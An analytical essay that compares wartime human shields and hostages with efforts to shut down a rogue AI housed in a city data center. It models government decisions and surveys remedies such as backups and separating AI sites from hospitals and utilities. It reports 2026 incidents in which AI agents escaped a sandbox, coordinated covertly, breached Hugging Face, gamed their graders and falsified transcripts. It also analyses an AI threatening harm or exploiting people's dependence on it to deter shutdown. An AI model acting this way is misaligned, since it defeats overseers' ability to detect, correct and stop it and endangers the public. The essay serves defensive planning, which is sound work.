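Protected people or facilities changed the timing or method of an attack in about half the cases. Al-Sahel is the only site in the table that an attacker publicly ruled out striking, though Israel also avoided some smaller areas in Gaza because of hostages. Russia still holds the Zaporizhzhia plant, but a river and minefields also protect its garrison.

A delay can decide the outcome when the target can move. The warning that spared Shaldan al-Najjar's neighbours in 2014 also let him escape, and Hamas may have used the weeks before the first al-Shifa raid to escape as well. Delay therefore protects the people in a stronghold better than it protects the stronghold itself, which cannot move.

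### The target's value and the attacker's losses

According to *The Paradox of Using Human Shields in War*, in *Ethics & International Affairs*, shields work only when guerrillas can bring enough civilians to protect a relatively minor target, such as an arms depot. An attacker who could hit many similar depots would do better to choose one without civilians nearby. On this argument, shields save only the depot where they are placed, and they do little for a headquarters that has no equivalent.

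The Beirut cases and the European Hospital fit this pattern, as does an earlier Israeli operation in Gaza on 9 May 2023. Shapira and Shafran Gittleman (2023), in *Proportionality in Warfare*, report that the operation killed three senior members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad and ten other people, including women and children. That was five months before Israel loosened its limits on civilian deaths, so the looser limits cannot explain every strike of this kind.

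Zaporizhzhia is an exception because Ukraine wants the plant back in working order. The more an attacker wants a site intact, the more reason it has not to shell it. By the same reasoning, Russia should have spared Azovstal, but it shelled the steelworks anyway.

The attacker's losses have a less consistent effect. In Mosul they led commanders to replace infantry with bombs and shells, which was worse for civilians. At Azovstal, bombs were a poor substitute for infantry against the deep bunkers, so the prospect of heavy losses helped the garrison.

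### After the protected people leave

In Gaza City, the Israeli army forced residents out of tower blocks and then destroyed the buildings, which fits the idea that protection ends when people leave. Most of the other cases fit it less well. Israeli troops entered al-Shifa hospital in November 2023 while at least 650 patients and 7,000 displaced people were still there, according to an essay critical of Israel published by the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German political foundation. Russia attacked Azovstal while some civilians were still inside.

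This generalisation has the weakest support of the four. When people leave a site, attackers have one less reason for restraint, but they often struck before the people left or had other reasons to keep waiting. At al-Sahel, staff moved the patients out and Israel still did not bomb the building. At Zaporizhzhia, the radiation hazard also threatens land, which nobody can evacuate.

### Bosnia in 1995

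The hostage crisis in Bosnia is outside this set of cases and serves as a check on it. On 25 May NATO aircraft bombed two ammunition bunkers near Pale, the Bosnian Serb capital, and hit six more the next day. By that afternoon more than 400 UN personnel were hostages or trapped in Serb-held territory, according to the UN report on the fall of Srebrenica. Serb television showed some of them handcuffed to possible targets. UN headquarters advised against further strikes unless a major violation left no choice. The UN commander in Bosnia was instructed to put the safety of UN personnel ahead of the mission.

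The Bosnian Serbs had done something similar on a smaller scale in April 1994, detaining about 150 UN personnel after NATO's first air strikes. According to the National Security Archive (2015), which publishes declassified documents, the Serbs had learned from a cycle of limited strikes, hostage-taking and negotiation to advance whenever they met no response.

The Serbs released the hostages between 2 and 18 June, but the restraint on bombing continued. On 9 June Bernard Janvier, the UN's top general in the former Yugoslavia, said that air power was unusable because "our soldiers are on the ground". He wanted the pause in bombing to last until political talks resumed, even if every hostage was freed, according to *International Decision Making in the Age of Genocide* (2015), the transcript of a conference of former officials.

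In July the Bosnian Serbs attacked Srebrenica, a town the UN had declared a "safe area". NATO's air strikes destroyed one tank. After taking the town, Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 men and boys.

From late June the UN had been quietly moving peacekeepers out of isolated posts. Schinella (2017), in *Bosnia, 1995*, writes that only a handful were in truly vulnerable positions when NATO began a much larger air campaign on 30 August, and he calls the redeployment a "critical enabler" of that campaign. On the first day the Serbs shot down a French aircraft and captured both crew members. NATO stopped bombing on 1 September so that Janvier could negotiate with the Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, but resumed four days later. The campaign ended on 20 September, according to the US Air Force's *1995*.

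Bosnia supports the claim about an attacker's own people. NATO countries had supplied many of the peacekeepers, and the UN put the peacekeepers' safety ahead of that of Bosnian civilians. The case differs in that the UN was supposed to protect these civilians, who were not the enemy's.

The hostages delayed the larger campaign by about three months but did not prevent it, and the delay was decisive for Srebrenica. The Serb general Milan Gvero later said his side decided to take the town after judging that the outside world would not react immediately.

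The target's value to NATO also rose. The massacre, followed by a mortar attack on 28 August that killed 37 people in a Sarajevo market, made it much harder for NATO to accept backing down again. A declassified US paper from the Clinton Library (2026) called for following through on threats "even if we suffer losses or additional hostages are taken" and for reducing the exposure of UN personnel.

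The idea that protection ends when the protected people leave fits this case only if it includes people the defender could still seize, who mattered more than those it already held. The release of the hostages in June did not end the restraint, because hundreds of other peacekeepers were still within the Serbs' reach. The redeployment that summer left fewer people exposed, but the UN had also formed a heavily armed reaction force and a Croatian offensive had weakened the Serbs, so nobody can say how much of the change in August came from the redeployment.

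### Why causes are hard to prove

The pause in Bosnia was secret. Senior US officials reluctantly endorsed it on 28 May, but the Dutch prime minister, Wim Kok, said he was never told, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015). Dutch troops were guarding Srebrenica at the time. If a government can be unaware of a pause that endangers its own soldiers, outside researchers will miss many cancelled strikes. These are harder to trace than bombings, which leave craters and witnesses, because a strike cancelled in a meeting may leave only a classified note. Counts based on public records will therefore tend to understate protection, while armies that want credit for restraint may overstate it.

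Leaders' explanations are also a poor guide to why bombing stopped. In June 1995 Mladić drafted an agreement that linked the hostages' release to an end to air strikes. Janvier told UN headquarters that he had refused to sign it, and the UN's later research found no evidence of a deal. Officials could therefore truthfully deny promising anything in return for the hostages, even though the bombing had stopped because of the hostages.

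Defenders also choose where to put captives, which distorts simple comparisons between tunnels with and without them. As an invented example, suppose that an attacker would bomb 30 percent of ordinary tunnels and 70 percent of senior commanders' tunnels if none held captives, and that holding a captive lowers either chance by 20 percentage points. If the defenders put captives in all of the commanders' tunnels and no others, the attacker bombs 50 percent of the tunnels with captives and 30 percent of those without. Captives would then appear to attract bombs, even though they made bombing less likely. Keeping captives in tunnels too deep to bomb would make them look more protective than they were.

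### Survey experiments

Survey experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers decide what each respondent reads. OpenGlobalRights describes a 2014 US experiment by political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino. Respondents read that American leaders had found a Taliban chemical weapons laboratory. Artillery could destroy it at no risk to US troops but would kill 200 Afghan civilians, whereas a house-to-house assault would kill no civilians. The researchers varied the number of American soldiers who would die in the assault from 5 to 50. Support for the artillery strike was lower when it would save fewer soldiers. Choosing artillery meant accepting 40 civilian deaths per soldier saved if the assault would kill 5 soldiers, and four if it would kill 50.

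This fits what happened in Mosul as infantry losses rose. In *Inconstant Care*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain and Israel and found that Israelis were the most inclined to protect their own soldiers. In another experiment, by Sagan and Valentino in 2015, the nationality of the civilians killed affected Americans' support for military action, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Public Opinion on Civilian Casualties in the War on Terror*.

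People still object to foreign deaths. In *Civilian casualties and public support for military action*, Johns and Davies report four experiments on representative samples in the United States and Britain, in which support fell as civilian deaths rose. Three of the experiments concerned air strikes and one a British ground intervention (Peace Science Digest summary). In a more recent US experiment by Allison, Herzog and Sukin, respondents preferred strikes with fewer civilian casualties even when those strikes were less likely to succeed (Peace Research Center Prague, *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*).

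The answers depend partly on how researchers ask the question. Carpenter and Montgomery repeated, with some variations, a key question from Sagan and Valentino's earlier survey, and found that Americans were more attached to the laws of war than the original results had suggested.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of human shields. To do that, researchers would have to describe the same strike and deaths to two groups, and tell only one that the defenders had deliberately put the civilians there. The closest work is a survey in Ukraine, *How Do Civilians Attribute Blame for State Indiscriminate Violence?*, which asked people whom they blame when rebels provoke a government into attacking civilians. Their answers depended partly on whether they had experienced violence themselves. The survey measured blame among people in the country at war, so it cannot show how voters in an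 attacking country would react.

### When protection was strongest

Protection was strongest under these conditions, though no single case met all of them:

- The attacker knew or suspected that protected people were there, but could not easily rescue or evacuate them.
- The harm would fall on the attacker's own people or territory.
- The target was replaceable or unable to escape, so leaving it alone cost little.
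- The attacker had a workable alternative, such as a siege, surveillance or a deal.
- The defender could renew the threat, as the Bosnian Serbs could while peacekeepers remained within reach.

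## Whether a rogue AI could be protected by people who depend on its data center

Suppose a rogue AI is running in a commercial data center in a large city, where a hospital group, two banks and a water company also rent computers. The government knows which building the AI is in and wants to stop it. No known AI system has avoided a shutdown because people depended on its site, or chosen a site for that reason.

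The wartime cases are a better guide to how a government would behave than to how a rogue AI would. Ministers would still have to weigh harm to bystanders against the danger of leaving a target alone, as they did with tunnels and bunkers. But software, unlike a garrison, can be in several places at once. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centers.

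The choices are harder at cloud sites like this one than at sites that only train models. Shutting down the site could hurt patients of the hospital group in the example. The group isn't a human shield in the legal sense, though, because nobody put its computers there to prevent an attack.

### Four ways in which stopping the AI could hurt people

People in and near the data center are in much the same position as families living above a tunnel, since a bomb could kill the technicians inside and the residents across the street. They would be easier to protect than the families in Gaza or Mosul, though, because police could clear the street in the government's own city and no snipers would shoot at people who left.

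A different risk arises when other people share the data center's power or cooling. If a clinic draws its electricity from the same substation, cutting off the substation also cuts off the clinic. The closest wartime parallel is the power line at Zaporizhzhia. If an engineer can disconnect the data center alone, most of this harm is avoided. A very large site would also have to power down gradually, because a sudden loss of demand can disturb the grid, as it did in Virginia.

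Functional dependence takes two forms, which need different remedies. The hospital's records may be stored on other computers in the same building. The hospital can then move them to another site if it has a recent copy. Or the hospital may use the rogue AI itself, for instance to decide which scans a doctor should read first. Moving that service would mean moving the AI, so the hospital needs a substitute, such as an older model or a doctor working from a list.

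In the remaining case, the AI system, or people working with it, threatens to cause harm if anyone attacks it. This is much closer to hostage-taking than to co-location, because the danger comes from the AI's response rather than from the government's weapon. It also requires the AI to control something that can hurt people. A threat to black out the grid that powers the AI's own computers would be hard to believe, like a Russian threat to cause a meltdown at Zaporizhzhia. A threat against a water plant in another city would be more believable, like a guard's threat against hostages in a Gaza tunnel.

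| Form | What harms people | Closest wartime case | Does cutting the site's power avoid the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People near the building | Blast and fire | Homes above Gaza's tunnels | Yes |
| Shared power or cooling | Loss of supply to neighbours | The power line at Zaporizhzhia | Only if engineers can isolate the site |
| Functional dependence | Loss of a service | Amazon's Gulf sites | No |
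| Explicit threat | The AI's response | Hostages in Gaza | Only if the AI stops before it can act |

### How far the wartime conditions apply

Protected people had the most effect in wartime when the attacker knew and cared about them, lost little by waiting and had another option, and when the defender could renew the threat. A domestic data center would meet some of these conditions better than a tunnel would, and others much worse.

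The government may not know who is at risk. A cloud operator knows who its customers are, but it may not know that one of them runs a hospital's drug-ordering system, or that a service at another site relies on this one, as some did in Amazon's UAE region. Patients the government doesn't know about can still die, but they don't protect the AI, just as the families in al-Jadida didn't protect the snipers on their roof.

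The government would probably worry more about the people at risk than attackers did in most of the wartime cases, because the patients and residents would be its own citizens and voters would know who had ordered the shutdown. Israel's concern for its hostages suggests that this can restrain an attacker a good deal. But Iraq bombarded its own citizens in Mosul, so such restraint isn't certain. If the data center were abroad, the government would have less domestic reason to hold back, but it would risk war with the host country.

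The comparison with a tunnel is weakest when it comes to waiting. A government that thought the AI might soon run somewhere else would want to act quickly, because it would see the AI as more like Nasrallah than like the gold that Israel said was under al-Sahel Hospital. If copies were already running elsewhere, the government would gain less by hurrying to destroy this one.

There are much better alternatives to bombing a data center than the wartime attackers had. The site's operator can cut its power or network connections without hurting anyone in the surrounding streets. The siege of Azovstal took weeks, but a successful power cut stops the AI at that site the same day. The residents' presence may therefore prevent a bombing without protecting the AI.

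An operator may not be able to cut the power at once. The batteries and generators that keep a hospital's records available in a blackout also keep every other computer in the building running, so someone has to turn off this backup power as well. People who need the services still lose them when the power is cut. The main advantage for them is that the data normally stays on the disks, whereas an explosion or the water from firefighting may destroy it.

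A defender has to be able to repeat the threat, which is easier with dependence than with hostages. Hamas had fewer captives after every exchange, but a hospital that relies on a computer system still relies on it from one threat to the next. Customers can reduce that dependence by moving their systems out of the data center, as most of Amazon's Gulf customers did. They can move faster if they have copies elsewhere and permission to use them. Unlike an army attacking a tunnel beneath civilians, a government that expects trouble can prepare by arranging both in advance.

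### The decision rule with a much more valuable target

In the earlier example, an attacker with *p* = 0.5, *V* = 100, *S* = 10, *C* = 20 and *B* = 10 held back once *w*, the weight on harm to protected people, exceeded 1.5. A rogue AI that endangered many people would be worth far more to stop than an ordinary bunker. If *V* rises to 1,000 and everything else stays the same, the attack is worth

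0.5 × 1,000 − 10 − 20*w* = 490 − 20*w*

and the alternative is still worth 10. The government now holds back only if *w* is above 24, so it would have to care about civilian harm 16 times as much as before.

Now suppose that copies of the AI run elsewhere, so that destroying this site has only a 0.05 chance of ending the danger. The attack is then worth 0.05 × 1,000 − 10 − 20*w*, or 40 − 20*w*, and the limit falls back to 1.5. The hospital's patients appear to protect the AI again, although their number hasn't changed. The limit fell because the copies make the attack less useful, much as a deep tunnel does.

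In the example so far, the government's best alternative is worth 10. Suppose instead that it can cut the power, which has the same 0.5 chance of success as a bomb but causes the government no losses of its own. Cutting the power also does half as much harm as a bomb, because it interrupts services but causes no blast.

| Weight *w* | Bombing | Cutting power | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 490 | 10 |
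| 24 | 10 | 260 | 10 |
| 49 | −490 | 10 | 10 |

Cutting power is better than bombing at every value of *w*, and better than the alternative until *w* reaches 49. The people near the building therefore make bombing harder to justify but do little to protect the AI.

Functional dependence is a greater obstacle to shutting the AI down. If all 20 units of harm come from lost services, a power cut does as much harm as a bomb and is worth 500 − 20*w*. That is 10 more than bombing is worth, but the government leaves the AI running if *w* is above 24.5. People who depend on the services can therefore protect an AI from a power cut as well as a bomb, while residents can protect it only from a bomb.

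All this assumes that success ends the danger for good, but one simulation of strikes on rival countries' AI programmes suggests that it might not. The simulation compared how long a country would take to reach a given level of AI with and without an attack that destroyed much of its AI computing capacity. Even when the attack destroyed 90 percent of the installed capacity, new computers soon made up most of the loss. Attacks on chip factories caused longer delays if they came early, but an attack in the last year of development never caused a delay of more than three years.

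Unlike a rival country, a rogue AI has no government to rebuild its data centers or give it the surviving computers, so the simulation may understate what a strike would achieve. But running an existing model generally takes far less computing power than training a new one, so destroying most of a country's capacity might not stop the AI. If a successful strike only delayed the AI, and the attacking government valued that delay at 200 instead of 1,000, the limit on *w* would fall from 24 to 4.

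The simulation counts computers and not casualties, so it cannot say whether the delay would be worth the harm to the public.

### Extreme responses that could do more harm than the AI

A central concern in the work of Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, is that a response could hurt the public more than it helps. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do quickly and alone, assuming that the AI has spread or soon will spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

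One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics and power grids. He roughly estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150, since each detonation covers about 100,000 square kilometres. Nobody knows how many computers would fail, because buildings weaken the pulse and only a real detonation could settle the question. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

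Vermeer adds a condition that the decision rule leaves out: the attack must damage the AI's ability to threaten people more than it damages people's ability to keep fighting the AI. An army that misses a commander in one tunnel can bomb another the following week, but a government that has wrecked its own power grid and communications may not be able to try again.

Shutting down the internet would also hurt the public, since financial systems, traffic control and public safety services rely on it. Vermeer doubts that one country could do it. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet. His last option is to release other AI programs to compete with the rogue one for computing power or to delete it. This would do less direct damage, but such programs don't exist yet and might escape control too.

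He concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and planning together before a crisis. His argument doesn't show that a hospital in the building would protect an AI, because he excludes local measures. He says that cutting power to a group of data centers or a region would probably be better than a nuclear pulse if authorities can identify specific targets. If nobody can locate the AI, however, the remaining options hurt almost everyone, and that harm is an obstacle to using them even if nobody has been placed near a target.

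### Dependence that builds up over years

Dependence might protect an AI even without a crisis or a threat. Companies and governments hand work to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better at it. They then move the staff who did it to other jobs and stop maintaining the old procedures. Each step may be sensible on its own. After ten years of this, a shutdown might halt payrolls, deliveries and hospital scheduling all at once, and officials who saw signs of trouble would be tempted to wait for stronger evidence.

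This argument is stronger than the comparison with tunnels because it doesn't depend on which building the AI is in. Suppose that the same model serves 30 sites, that shutting it down at each would do 20 units of harm, and that the government suspects every copy. Then *C* is 600. Even with *V* at 1,000 and *p* at 0.5, the government holds back once *w* exceeds 0.8.

Recent outages suggest that societies have not reached this point. After the fire in Daejeon, South Koreans could still phone the emergency line, and most of Amazon's customers in the UAE resumed work from other regions. But those outages affected ordinary computer systems, in places where many staff still knew how to work without them. We can't infer from them how a hospital would cope if it had replaced its schedulers with AI years earlier.

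The argument also holds only if people depend on the particular AI that has gone wrong. A hospital that can switch to a competitor's model, or to last year's version, loses much less. It could find out whether the switch works by practicing regularly with the substitute.

### Why an AI might not accept limits that protect civilians

Enemies sometimes agree, often without saying so, to leave certain people or places alone. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that it would be hard for humans and an AI to agree on such limits. He means AIs with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with ours and the ability to plan around what others will do.

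He represents the problem as a game. If both sides fight a limited war, each gets 0.4. If both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Let *x* be the chance that the other side will show restraint. Showing restraint is then worth 0.4*x*, and total war is worth 0.1 + 0.2*x*, so restraint is the better choice only if *x* is above one half. Both sides would prefer a limited war, but neither will choose one unless it thinks the other probably will too.

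Following the economist Thomas Schelling, Goldstein argues that opponents often build this trust around obvious stopping points, such as a shoreline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Many of these work because they apply to both sides, as when a government offers to spare the enemy's cities in exchange for the safety of its own. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory that people could offer to spare in return. Goldstein adds that data centers may be inside cities, in which case there may be no obvious way to attack the AI without killing many civilians.

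That last point is less persuasive when the operator still controls the site and can cut its power than in the kind of conflict Goldstein describes, where the AI might be able to defend its data centers or run them from a country that protects it.

The wartime cases also suggest that restraint depends less on such agreements than Goldstein's argument implies. Israel avoided places where it believed hostages were being held because it wanted them back, even though Hamas had not spared anyone in return. A government dealing with a data center in its own capital would likewise have reason to protect its citizens whatever the AI did. Goldstein's argument mainly casts doubt on whether the AI would spare people and whether it would keep a promise to do so.

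This matters most if the AI makes an explicit threat. In the example where *V* is 1,000, a 10 percent chance that the AI will respond to an attack by doing 5,000 units of harm adds 500 to *C* and lowers the limit on *w* from 24 to about 0.9. On these numbers, the threat protects the AI far better than the patients in the building do, even though the AI probably won't carry it out.

But suppose the government also sees an 8 percent chance that the AI will do the same harm if left alone. Holding back would then carry 400 units of expected harm, so attacking adds only 100, and the limit rises to 4. If the AI is equally likely to do the harm whether or not it is attacked, the threat has no effect and the limit returns to 24. So a threat deters the government only if it believes that doing as the AI demands would make people safer.

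Goldstein's discussion of bargaining gives a reason to doubt that a government would grant a rogue AI a truce. An AI that gained time or computing power from one deal could use it to demand more in the next. Goldstein describes a bargain over an off switch as a bargain over power itself, since whoever wins it is stronger afterwards. Israel granted Hamas truces in exchange for hostages partly because it expected to remain much stronger. A government that expected the AI to grow stronger during a truce would be less willing to grant one.

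One of Goldstein's remedies is a published "price list", an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard. The list might match each human city to a cluster of computers that people would destroy if the city were attacked. His own point about geography raises a problem for this idea, because if the computers are in a city, destroying them could harm the people the threat is meant to protect.

### A threat to humanity and uncertain early evidence

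If the AI could kill millions of people, one could object that these comparisons don't matter, because no hospital full of patients would outweigh that many deaths. On this view, a government should destroy the site and accept the deaths it causes. The objection is hard to answer if officials are sure that the danger is real and that an attack will end it, and if no gentler method will work. The rule gives the same result, because a large enough *V* outweighs any fixed *wC*.

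Officials are unlikely to be that sure at the start. They may know only that a system is behaving strangely and that a network has been attacked. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which people playing senior US officials had to diagnose a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents before recommending a response. Goldstein explains that a diagnosis could stay uncertain because test scores don't translate into a chance of winning a conflict, AI systems can behave differently outside their test settings, and there has been no similar conflict to learn from.

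Suppose the AI is either as dangerous as officials fear, with *V* at 1,000, or harmless, with *V* at 0. The other values are the same as in the original example.

| Chance that the AI is dangerous | Expected *V* | The government holds back if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40 | 0 |
| 10% | 100 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 500 | 11.5 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 24 |

At 10 percent, the possible catastrophe justifies no more civilian harm than the ordinary bunker did. At 4 percent, an attack isn't worthwhile even for a government that ignores civilian harm. The result depends on the size of the catastrophe, so someone who puts *V* at a million will want to attack on much weaker evidence. But the same reasoning would justify bombing a city data center after almost any serious alarm, and most of those alarms would be false.

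The value of waiting for better evidence can also be calculated. With a 10 percent chance of danger and *w* at 1, attacking now is worth 50 − 10 − 20, or 20. If the government waits until it knows the truth, it attacks only in the one case in ten where the AI is dangerous, so waiting is worth a tenth of 500 − 10 − 20, or 47. Waiting is better than attacking now as long as the chance of a successful attack stays above 0.23. If that chance falls to 0.05 in the meantime, waiting is worth only 2.

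These calculations leave out any harm the AI does during the wait, and the government would have to guess how fast its chances of success were falling. But they show that it can make sense to delay for reasons unrelated to the hospital, so here too it would be hard to measure how much the hospital protected the AI.

Uncertainty is also a reason to prefer a power cut to bombing. Under the earlier assumptions about a power cut, and with a 10 percent chance of danger, cutting power is worthwhile until *w* reaches 4, compared with 1.5 for bombing. If the alarm is false, the operator can switch the building back on. Some patients may have suffered by then, but a mistaken bombing would kill people and leave less to restore.

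### The 2026 incidents at OpenAI

Events at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, give a real example of weak early evidence. In the summer of 2026, the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, AI systems that take actions with software tools, in an environment meant to cut them off from the internet. Some of the agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

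By its own account, OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents in training runs started leaving messages for one another through a shared internal service. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a security test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, staff found that agents had taken over the shared service, so they took it offline and closed the weaknesses they had found. Tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and began to contain it the next day.

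OpenAI took 12 days to begin containing agents that had reached the internet, and none of that delay was due to people depending on its systems. The company says the activity did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products. The model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Staff could have stopped the tests without depriving the public of anything, but they did not yet understand how serious the problem was.

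The agents' aim was also narrower than the word "rogue" might suggest. OpenAI describes their actions as a by-product of trying to pass the tests. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked.

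The investigators had six days on site and looked mostly at one week in July. They relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. Officials who had to decide quickly whether an AI was dangerous might therefore rely on records the AI had altered.

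METR's earlier assessments were fairly reassuring about deliberate resistance to shutdown. In a progress report before the July attack, METR (2026) found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks, but it knew of none that, outside artificial scenarios, had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. According to a summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents inside four leading AI companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against active efforts to shut them down.

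After the attack, one of the investigators took a darker view in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which calls the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last one. The two assessments are compatible, because a system that is easy to stop can still do damage before anyone decides to stop it. The July attack is good evidence that hundreds of agents can cooperate outside their instructions and that their developer can miss it for days, but not that an AI could survive a determined shutdown or would use hospital patients to prevent one.

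In the attack, agents ran code on 41 of the machines that Hugging Face used to serve data to its users. OpenAI's assurance about data and availability covers its own customers, not Hugging Face's. If agents got into a hospital's records system in the same way, the staff would have to choose between shutting the system down and leaving the agents inside.

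## How governments could stop an AI system without cutting off the public

The hospital's choice would be easier if staff could disconnect the computers the agents were using and keep the rest running. Governments need the same ability on a larger scale. Selective shutdown means stopping particular computers, sites or connections while leaving essential services running. Most of the preparation has to happen before anyone knows which system will go wrong.

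### What players asked for in RAND's exercise

RAND ran Robot Insurgency, its two-hour exercise on rogue AI agents, four times over two months starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, players learned that a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. The second turn was set a week later. By then, investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread around the world and begun taking over factories for no known reason.

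Smith and colleagues list 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials. Eleven of those officials were the only players in one run, so the players in the other three runs were mostly analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

In every run, players doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the systems under attack. They wanted to switch off only the infected or most vulnerable systems, but thought the government was poorly equipped to do that too. They also asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug. The closest they had was the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is far too general to identify specific pumps or servers to disconnect.

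Players expected their emergency measures to have serious economic and social effects but didn't know how large these would be, so they had no figure for *C*, the expected harm to protected people in the decision rule. Without one, an official can't tell whether disconnecting a city's water controls would hurt more people than the agents would.

Players' preferred response also depended on who had attacked. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war, but if rogue agents were responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. A government could hardly do both, but isolating data centers that might be compromised made sense in either case. This gives selective shutdown an advantage over a military response, because it can begin before anyone has identified the attacker.

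Fear of further attacks pushed players towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. In the earlier calculation, waiting for better evidence was worthwhile, but in this scenario people were already dying.

Nobody in the exercise tried to disconnect anything, so it is better evidence of what people would ask for in such a crisis than of what would work. Smith and colleagues sort the players into officials and analysts, with no category for the engineers who run power grids, hospitals or cloud sites, so the doubts about a wide shutdown may come mainly from people who would order it rather than carry it out. The four groups also worked from nearly the same script, which partly explains their agreement. RAND may give players in later runs faster ways to identify the attacker, or better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the first four could show whether such preparation changes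 decisions.

### Backups and manual operation

A government can switch off a hospital's computers much more freely if the hospital can work without them for a few days. Players in all four runs wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care. In the earlier power-cut example, where *V* was 1,000 and all 20 units of harm came from lost services, the government held back once *w* exceeded 24.5. If backups reduce that harm to 5 units, the government holds back only once *w* exceeds 98.

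Backups against a rogue AI need more care than backups against a fire, because a copy that updates every few minutes will also contain whatever the agents have changed. OpenAI took 12 days to begin containing its agents. A hospital that took that long to notice an intrusion would have to restore a copy from before the agents arrived, then re-enter all later prescriptions and test results from paper records, if staff had kept any. It would need several copies of different ages, stored where the agents couldn't reach them.

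Manual operation takes staff time. A water company has to keep people who can open valves by hand and check the water without the control system. A hospital has to practise with paper charts while treating patients, which carries some risk because paper is slower. Managers looking for savings will find these drills easy to cut because they produce nothing in a normal year. Governments would probably have to pay for them or make them compulsory.

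Players in one run pointed out that agents might also have compromised the telecommunications network, and asked for a separate, trusted means of communication. The same weakness could undermine a hospital's plans, because telephoning the pharmacy is a good substitute for an ordering system only if the telephones don't depend on the same failed network.

### Separating essential services from AI computing

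Under a policy of separation, hospitals and utilities would not share buildings, power supplies or control software with the most capable AI systems. The hospital group, banks and water company in the earlier example would rent computers somewhere else, so the operator could cut the AI's power without cutting theirs.

Even after the servers are moved, hidden links between sites, as in Amazon's UAE region, could still cut off the public. For instance, a hospital's servers might be in a safe building while its login system is still in the AI's building. Separation also doesn't help a hospital that uses the rogue AI itself.

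The main cost is duplicate capacity. Operators put many customers in one building because sharing the cooling, guards and spare machines is cheaper. Other sites may not have room for those customers in an emergency. Experts quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) said the Pentagon and other US national security agencies have little slack to replace lost data center capacity, particularly in wartime. A hospital group would probably also struggle to find replacement computers in the same crisis, so it would have to separate its systems beforehand.

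Someone also has to know which services depend on which sites. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for a US authority to coordinate the dependencies between water, power and data systems. That authority could keep the list of services and sites that RAND's players lacked. American Security Project also wants at least $2 billion more spent on cyber and physical defenses by 2030. That would help keep attackers out of AI sites, but hospitals would still need their own computers elsewhere.

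Some services need more separation than others. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that governments should ask which assets and workloads can go in which countries, and under what conditions. The same question is useful within a country. Two companies training AI models can share a building with little risk to the public, but an ambulance dispatch system probably shouldn't share one with either.

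Moving hospital and bank services off an AI site would probably make the site only slightly more tempting as a target for a foreign enemy. Iran attacked Amazon's sites in the Gulf even though banks depended on them. The separated services would also be more likely to survive a strike.

### Building AI sites far from cities

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, have proposed building AI data centers far from cities. The idea is part of a scheme they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a country that tries to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. According to *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025), the rural sites are meant to let rivals target the data centers without killing civilians.

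Keeping data centers far from where people live would reduce deaths from blast and fire. If a data center has become a military objective, this distance also fits the duty in Article 58 of Additional Protocol I to keep military objectives out of densely populated areas as far as feasible.

The same change can make a rival more willing to attack. In the first worked example, with *V* at 100 and 20 units of civilian harm, the rival held back once *w* exceeded 1.5. If moving the site reduces the harm to 5 units, the strike is worth 40 − 5*w*, compared with 10 for the best alternative, so the limit rises to 6. The rival would then have to care four times as much about civilian harm before it held back.

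Fear of retaliation may matter more than any of this. Suppose the strike also has a 1 percent chance of starting a war in which the attacker would lose 10,000 units. That adds 100 to *S*, and the strike is no longer worthwhile even for an attacker who ignores civilian deaths. The building's location might therefore make little difference to whether one nuclear power attacks another. It would matter more to a country whose enemies had little reason to fear its response.

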